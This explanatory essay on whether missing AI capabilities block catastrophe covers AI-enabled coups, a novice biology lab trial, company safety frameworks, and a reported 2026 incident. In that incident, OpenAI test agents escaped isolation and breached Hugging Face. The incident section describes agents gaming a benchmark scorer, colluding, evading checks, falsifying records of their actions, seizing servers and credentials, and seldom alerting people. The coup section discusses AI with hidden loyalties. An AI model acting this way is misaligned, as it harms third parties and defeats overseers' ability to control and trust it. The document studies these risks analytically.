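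The human operators who remain can still be caught. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 cases left the address of their own server and several access keys exposed. Such mistakes show that AI doesn't automatically make its users careful, but nobody can count the operators who avoided them.

Most users also have reasons to limit the damage. Extortionists need victims who can pay, spies need functioning governments to spy on, and states may fear retaliation. These motives make human-directed extinction much less likely than human-directed theft, and most human-directed misuse would probably cause a sub-existential catastrophe at worst. The exceptions are people who set off something they can't stop and people who want mass death. Biological misuse gets so much attention because of the second group.

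### Coups and the replacement of human cooperation

People who use AI to seize a country may need it to have many capabilities. Dictators rely on soldiers to use force, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation by replacing them. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could then take power with a very small group, or even alone.

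They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, military control, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking. It could also run robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and colleagues say that this is far beyond today's AI. They describe three ways in which it could help someone seize power:

- Institutions could replace their staff with AI that is loyal to one leader.
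- The head of an AI project could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which they would hide until they were running a country's weapons.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power.

Even when a human supplies the goal and the authority, the AI may still need many capabilities. An AI with a secret loyalty, for example, must be able to conceal it, and GTG-1002's operators did not need concealment from Claude.

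The number of capabilities AI must supply depends on how many people are willing to help. A president whose army supports him may need nothing from AI, while one whose army would refuse needs a substitute for it. The substitute need not replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. AI could also strengthen an ordinary coup by improving its propaganda and strategy, or help an elected leader find weaknesses in the constitution. These routes require fewer AI capabilities because people do most of the work, but those people can change their minds. Once the ruler has power, AI could make his position safer by replacing striking workers and eventually the supporters who helped him.

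Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any single person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. A coup would then still require other people's cooperation, even if AI acquired every capability on the list. They concede that a powerful leader might remove some of these protections.

A coup that succeeds in this way might not leave the human in charge. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI secretly had other goals, it would then have weapons, a workforce and authority that it might never have acquired alone. Davidson and colleagues also allow that a human coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems behind it took power themselves.

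## The laboratory trial with novices and hands-on skill as a bottleneck

Human operators can supply only the capabilities they have. If a route to catastrophe requires work in a biology laboratory, someone has to do that work by hand, and a novice has no practice at it. Much of what an experienced biologist knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and demonstration and find hard to write down. AI models already answer written questions about biology very well, so a novice's lack of tacit knowledge is a good candidate for a weak link that better answers can't fix.

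Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this with people doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They call the study the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

### What the trial measured

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

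The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The primary endpoint, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test, was completing all three, so it treats the route as conjunctive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains this choice on the grounds that someone who fails at any one of the three can't make a virus from start to finish.

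| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and it becomes significant if we count only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

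### Why rare successes hide smaller gains

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial had 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. For example, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA.

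With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It had a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

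The same proportional gain is much easier to detect on a step that many people complete. A trial needs about 43 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, and about 390 in each group for a doubling from 6% to 12%.

Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 they monitored. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Under a statistical model that allowed for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

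After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, but a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. For the actual core sequence, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI probably helped novices a little without transforming what they could do.

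### Instructions are plentiful and practice is scarce

Novices gain far more from AI on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from the same month, recruited 57 novices for written questions, programming and computer-based biology tasks. According to Scale Labs, which ran it with SecureBio and two universities, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the contrast is what the weakest-link argument would predict if the bottleneck were now practised skill rather than written knowledge.

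Other details of the laboratory trial also suggest that hands-on skill was a bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

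Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn such skills from hands-on mentors and that reading can't replace them. Even skilled people may not be enough. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past state weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how the programmes organised and managed the work and on whether staff could learn from one another. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller programmes, such as South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group. Secrecy made these constraints worse, because people who have to hide their work can't share it freely.

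A novice acting alone would have to do more than the 5% of participants who finished, because the trial did not test every requirement. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying their own products from one to the next.

But the history concerns programmes that wanted usable weapons, and it predates current AI. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already weakened parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier. Poor planning and coordination also partly held the old programmes back, and Olvera lists planning and coordination among the things AI can help with in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*.

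The barrier is also lower for some skills than the general argument implies. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although biologists traditionally learn this from a mentor. Five people completed the whole core sequence within eight weeks with neither AI nor a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience for protection, because they judge that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier to the difficult routes but delays the easy ones by only a few months of practice.

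Sceptics often argue by multiplying probabilities. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of completing all seven, and concludes that the total would remain extremely low even with help on some of them. By the same arithmetic, an AI that made three of the seven steps certain would raise the total from 0.8% to 6%, an eightfold increase.

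The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, which the trial gives some reason to doubt. Nobody could try to produce the virus without first growing cells. If skill at assembling DNA had been unrelated to skill at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they suggest that a few able people succeeded repeatedly. Such a person has a much better chance of completing all the steps than the average success rates imply.

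### How much of the failure came from bad advice

The novices lacked reliable answers as well as hands-on skill, and a novice is badly placed to notice a model's mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people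 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the trial's count.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Most of those with a workable plan still failed, even in a well-stocked laboratory with unlimited attempts. Bad advice and poor hands-on skill were therefore both obstacles, but they call for different forecasts, because better models can remove bad advice within months, while hands-on skill takes practice. The difference also matters for efforts to prevent misuse by removing biological knowledge from models, which work only if the user needs that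 knowledge.

### Later models and more experienced users

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. This doesn't show that novices who receive better advice will succeed in the laboratory. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. We therefore can't determine from the 2025 result how much a novice would gain from AI today.

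Newer laboratory benchmarks test AI without people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point of a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they did better with a one-sentence hint. The criteria reflect what the original laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice could score badly. Still, the result suggests that a novice's AI adviser may lack judgement as well as being unable to do the physical work, and that an expert who can provide the hint will get better advice from it.

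Experienced users also already have much of the tacit knowledge, can recognise a wrong answer, and know what to ask next. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A researcher who helped run the trial notes in a METR post (2026) that such a study measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, so it may underestimate what more practised users could do. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, the kind developers need for decisions about biological thresholds.

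The METR post calls for studies of whether AI helps teams of experts, which are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. It also proposes repeating trials with novices about every six months. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than one leading biology benchmark cost. It also established how novices perform without AI, so a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial would be easier to interpret.

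### Robots and outside laboratories

A user who lacks laboratory skills may be able to hire an automated laboratory to do the work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one in Boston to make a harmless test protein more cheaply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the model designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and beat the previous record for cost by 40%. People still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, but they didn't need to be skilled at pipetting.

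Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people still chose the problem, set the limits of the experiments and provided better biological materials partway through. The largest improvement came in the round when the team introduced those materials and also gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to the model. Smaller set-ups also depend on people. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model directed a laboratory robot through a routine task, but a human assistant had to photograph the robot's workspace and tell the model where everything was.

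Automation therefore replaces some hands-on skill but creates a need for other skills. Ouagrham-Gormley said in a George Mason University podcast (2024) that new technologies, including AI, bring problems of their own, which take new expertise to solve. A commercial laboratory employs people with that expertise, but it can also check its customers and refuse their orders. Someone who buys a robot avoids this screening but has to learn to run the robot. For misuse, the bottleneck may shift from hands-on skill to access, which depends on how carefully companies screen their customers rather than on progress in AI.

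### Small gains over many attempts

An average 1.4-fold gain may still matter if enough people try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's fear that many malicious but otherwise average people could get access to powerful AI and sooner or later one of them would kill millions.

If 1,000 people each attempt something with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, that figure rises to about 13%. If three times as many people also try because AI makes the attempt look feasible, it rises to about 34%. In this example, the extra attempts raise the chance of a success more than the extra skill does.

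The number of attempts is the weakest part of the argument. Biological attacks have been very rare, and the practitioners Olvera interviewed don't attribute this only to a lack of skill. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and people who want to cause harm can nearly always find an easier way. AI that makes biology easier also makes many of the alternatives easier. The argument applies mainly to the few people who want mass death for its own sake, and nobody knows how many of them would try.

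## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the harm that incomplete capability sets can do

An AI system can do harm while it still lacks much of what a takeover would need. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents did so without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

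Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so many of their figures are rough.

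### An attack for the sake of a test score

In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for others, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the proof. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 of them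 joined the attack.

OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR concludes that the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the proof they already had.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to steal, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR estimates that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, but an AI classified the motives and METR did not have time to check its work closely.

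Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator access over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

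Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to the attack, partly because the agents had stored credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

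### What the agents failed at and what they did not try

The table sorts the agents' behaviour by capability.

| Capability | What the agents did | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Found unknown flaws and took over servers | Never found a general way to fool the scorer |
| Cooperation | Divided up the work, shared tools and signed messages | Sometimes overwrote one another's work |
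| Planning | Ran joint projects for several days | Based many of them on a false belief about the scorer |
| Deception | Evaded automated checks and falsified some records of their own actions | Seldom tried to hide from people |
| Persuasion | Talked other agents into sacrificing their own chances | Decided not to email the owner of a dataset |
| Destruction | Obtained a key that could delete servers | The agent that considered using it held back |

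The last column includes both failures and things the agents chose not to do, and only the failures are evidence that a capability was missing. The agents tried hard to fool the scorer and to erase earlier signs of cheating from their transcripts, and METR found no case in which they succeeded. Even this evidence is limited, because the agents might have succeeded with more time. Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish.

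The agents' clearest weakness was judgement. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. When agents began to lose access on 13 July, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. An AI that misread its situation so badly would have trouble staying ahead of people trying to shut it down.

An agent that had obtained someone's email credentials asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get past security. The first agent dropped the idea, so nobody knows whether the email would have worked. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome might record persuasion as a missing capability, although AI models have out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments.

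Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This caution was unreliable. Over 90% of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began soon joined it, often after noting that it was outside their task. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one.

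METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations of such incidents to examine this. The answer matters to the weakest-link argument because a missing motive gives much less protection than a missing capability. Developers may need years to add a missing capability, but a user who wants destruction can supply the motive in one sentence if the model will obey.

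### How agents supply one another's missing capabilities

The weakest-link argument assumes that no second AI system supplies what the first one lacks. In this attack, one agent found working credentials and a first flaw, another turned such a flaw into control of a server, and hundreds of others built on their work. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a long time.

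Suppose an attack needs k separate discoveries and each of n agents has an independent chance p of making each one. If every discovery becomes available to all of them, the chance that the group makes the full set is

$$\big(1 - (1-p)^n\big)^k$$

If p is 0.5% and three discoveries are needed, a single agent has about a one in eight million chance of making all three, while a group of 1,200 has about a 99% chance. The group's real advantage is smaller, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, and adding more copies doesn't help if none of them can find a flaw. Even so, testing one agent alone could make a group look far safer than it is.

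On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model also found stored keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal system. Persistence is the stage of autonomous replication with the weakest evidence of success, but here later agents restored the access even though the agents that first gained it were not there to defend it.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. In later experiments, its production set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often customers' agents would attack infrastructure, but better evidence about what such agents can do without safeguards.

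### Two smaller events

Other developers' agents have also attacked real organisations during tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Because the set-up was at fault, these breaches are weaker evidence of whether the models could escape from a well-secured test.

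The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent could write the code but could not persuade the maintainer to accept it, so the attempt failed for lack of one capability, as the weakest-link argument would predict. We can't tell from one refusal how many other maintainers would have refused.

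### How severe these events were

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. In a "deviation", the mildest grade, an AI system departs from what people intended but the harm stays limited. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can still stop, though with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is effectively permanent.

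On this scale, the Hugging Face intrusion is a deviation. It was technically impressive, but nobody appears to have been hurt, and the two companies regained control within weeks. A catastrophe that AI systems caused on their own, but that fell short of existential, would usually count as a bounded loss of control. The scale fits human-directed misuse less well, because an AI that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user wants.

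Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path from incident to existential catastrophe into steps. If a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, and intervention fails, the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. It becomes existential only if people also fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence. The Hugging Face attack had real effects, but they reached only a few organisations, and intervention worked, though late.

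### Two larger events

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malicious software damages 50 power-station generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without electricity. Some areas get their power back within a day, while others wait weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Either figure would meet Shevlane and colleagues' threshold for extreme harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

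An attacker would need to break into industrial equipment and know how to damage it. It would not need to win people's trust, raise a fortune or survive without human workers, because the harm comes from disabling services that nothing else can quickly replace. The Hugging Face agents showed some of the required skill, but their success against cloud servers is weak evidence that they could damage a generator. They also left many traces. Similar traces from an attack on one power station would help the operators of another protect it.

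A serious epidemic could kill far more people. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than the ten million that Sotala requires for a catastrophic risk. Someone who used AI to cause an epidemic of that size would still need laboratory skills, or people or machines to supply them. But a contagious pathogen spreads by itself once it is released, so the number of deaths then depends on the disease and how people respond rather than on what the AI can do. By contrast, someone attacking infrastructure usually has to disable more targets to do more damage.

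Neither event would come close to causing extinction. Engineers would restore the power, and most people would survive even an epidemic several times as deadly as Covid-19. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why no one anywhere would survive and adapt.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an AI could be dangerous even without the powers that sceptics find hardest to believe in. Its hypothetical AI lacks advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, but has speed, memory and superior planning. The essay compares the AI to an army, which can win without being better than its enemy in every respect. However, it also gives the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable and a far more accurate picture of the world than any human has, so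 the scenario does not describe an AI with the judgement of the Hugging Face agents.

### Whether a disaster warns people or weakens them

One hopeful view is that smaller disasters will come first and frighten people into building better defences. If so, AI systems with incomplete capabilities are almost useful, because people can learn from them what is wrong while the damage can still be repaired. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by shutting down the model, rebuilding the compromised systems, letting outside investigators in and monitoring its agents' reasoning more widely.

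But OpenAI had received several smaller warnings first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

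So a warning can be too small to have much effect, or it can come too late. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. There is some reason to fear this, because these agents wrote down their plans at length and seldom tried to hide them from people, while more capable agents might leave much less evidence.

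Attackers learn from such events too. OpenAI expects them to refine groups of agents like these and use them deliberately, which it calls a credible near-term threat.

A disaster large enough to frighten everyone may also destroy some of the defences against something worse. Hospitals, power companies and governments help prevent catastrophes and help people recover from them, so damage to these institutions weakens both prevention and recovery. A later attack then requires less capability to succeed, even if AI systems have not improved.

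Which effect wins depends on their sizes. Let M be the margin between an AI's present skill and the level that would overwhelm society's defences, and let the AI improve by a points a year. Without a disaster, it reaches that level after M/a years. Now suppose a disaster removes D points of the margin and prompts people to improve their defences by d points a year, where d is less than a. The time becomes

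$$\frac{M - D}{a - d}$$

which is longer than before only if

$$\frac{d}{a} > \frac{D}{M}$$

In the earlier example of biological warfare, the margin is 30 points and the AI improves by 10 points a year, so the danger arrives after three years. If a disaster removes half the margin and people do nothing, it arrives after a year and a half. If defences then improve by 5 points a year, it again arrives after three years, and if they improve by 8 points a year, after seven and a half.

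The Hugging Face attack barely reduced society's safety margin, so even a modest improvement in security would leave people safer than before. An epidemic or a long blackout would require a much larger response, from people who were ill or had no electricity. The hopeful view is therefore most plausible for events big enough to get attention but too small to damage the institutions that have to respond.

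A major disaster might also slow AI progress. Data centres need electricity, and chip factories depend on trade that an epidemic could interrupt. If the disaster that removed half the margin also halved the AI's rate of improvement, the danger would still arrive after three years, even without better defences. Governments might also restrict AI development if they blamed AI for the disaster.

They might do the opposite if too few people were left to run essential services. A government that had lost many of its power engineers and officials might have no better choice than to hand their work to AI systems. Those systems would then have access to the power grid without having hacked it or persuaded anyone to let them in.

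## Company safety frameworks and release decisions that rest on a missing capability

A company must decide whether to release a new AI model, and with which safeguards, before it sees how people will use it. OpenAI makes this decision under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies set capability thresholds for separate domains, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model that crosses a threshold in one domain needs stronger safeguards, even if it is weak in the others.

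If a model stays below a capability threshold, the company needs a reason to think the safeguards tied to that threshold are unnecessary. Companies usually make an inability argument, which is that the model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires. This is the weakest-link argument applied to a single model. It is a weaker claim than a forecast of when catastrophe could happen, because it implies nothing about the next model.

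### An inability argument from top to bottom

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and railway industries already use them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. For familiar kinds of attack, the argument has five steps:

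1. The developer lists the attacks that matter, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
2. The model would have to lift this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.
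3. Puzzles stand in for the real attack. The solver has to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. One set of puzzles tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
4. The model scores below the apprentice's level.
5. The testers got the best out of the model, so the score reflects what an attacker could achieve with it.

Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and to withdraw the model if necessary.

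Every step depends on a premise that may be false.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The list of attacks is complete | Governments keep some methods secret |
| A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones | A model with a jagged profile may fail at the easy ones and succeed at the hard ones |
| The puzzles predict success in real attacks | Developers have a motive to choose tasks their model is bad at, and skills may interact |
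| The passing score matches the skill of real attackers | Volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Attackers may have better data, or the model may do badly on purpose |
| The developer can deal with new attacks in time | Damage may be too quick, withdrawal is expensive, and nobody can recall a model with public weights |

Goemans and colleagues raise all of these objections except the one about jagged profiles. They recommend testing at least the easiest attacks because, they argue, a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is reasonable if a model's skill at every attack depends on one general ability. But a model might be poor at writing deceptive emails and excellent at finding flaws in code, and a criminal who writes his own emails would only need its help with the code.

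An inability argument is therefore also conjunctive, because every premise has to hold. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 74%. A false premise wouldn't make the model dangerous, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is safe. This is why Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

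Their definition of uplift is also limited, as they acknowledge, because it counts only help that moves an attacker up a tier. It would not count AI that let a state agency attack ten times as many targets with no more skill than before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which a system stays behind several "red lines", but disclaims any suggestion that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

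### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

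- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The second condition requires planning as well as hacking, but meeting the first is enough. Neither condition requires the model to persuade anyone, make money or survive an attempt to shut it down.

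The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had the source code of a widely used browser and took 29 hours to find flaws and break out of the browser's protections. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

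Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures could have supported an argument that Astra was below Critical. OpenAI gave more weight to the successes, which was reasonable because a success proves that a model can do something at least once, whereas a failure may be due to the test. Whether a browser, an operating system and Irregular's targets amount to "many" critical systems is still a matter of judgement.

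OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and it monitors the model's reasoning and actions so it can stop tasks that look unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

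### A model restricted in one domain and cleared in others

OpenAI placed the same model, Astra, below its Critical threshold in biology and chemistry and below its High threshold in AI self-improvement. The biology classification is a clear example of an inability argument. Critical means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI thinks the bottlenecks include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests of skills related to biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical.

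Astra came closest to a threshold on a test of predicting whether variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set them partly by consulting outside experts. The argument also holds only if the user depends on the model for the design step. An expert who already had a design, or another tool that could produce one, might need Astra only for the other steps.

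Anthropic made similar distinctions for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released the same month. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons, or the higher threshold for autonomy. That threshold requires a model to be able to replace large groups of leading scientists, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress might be harmful.

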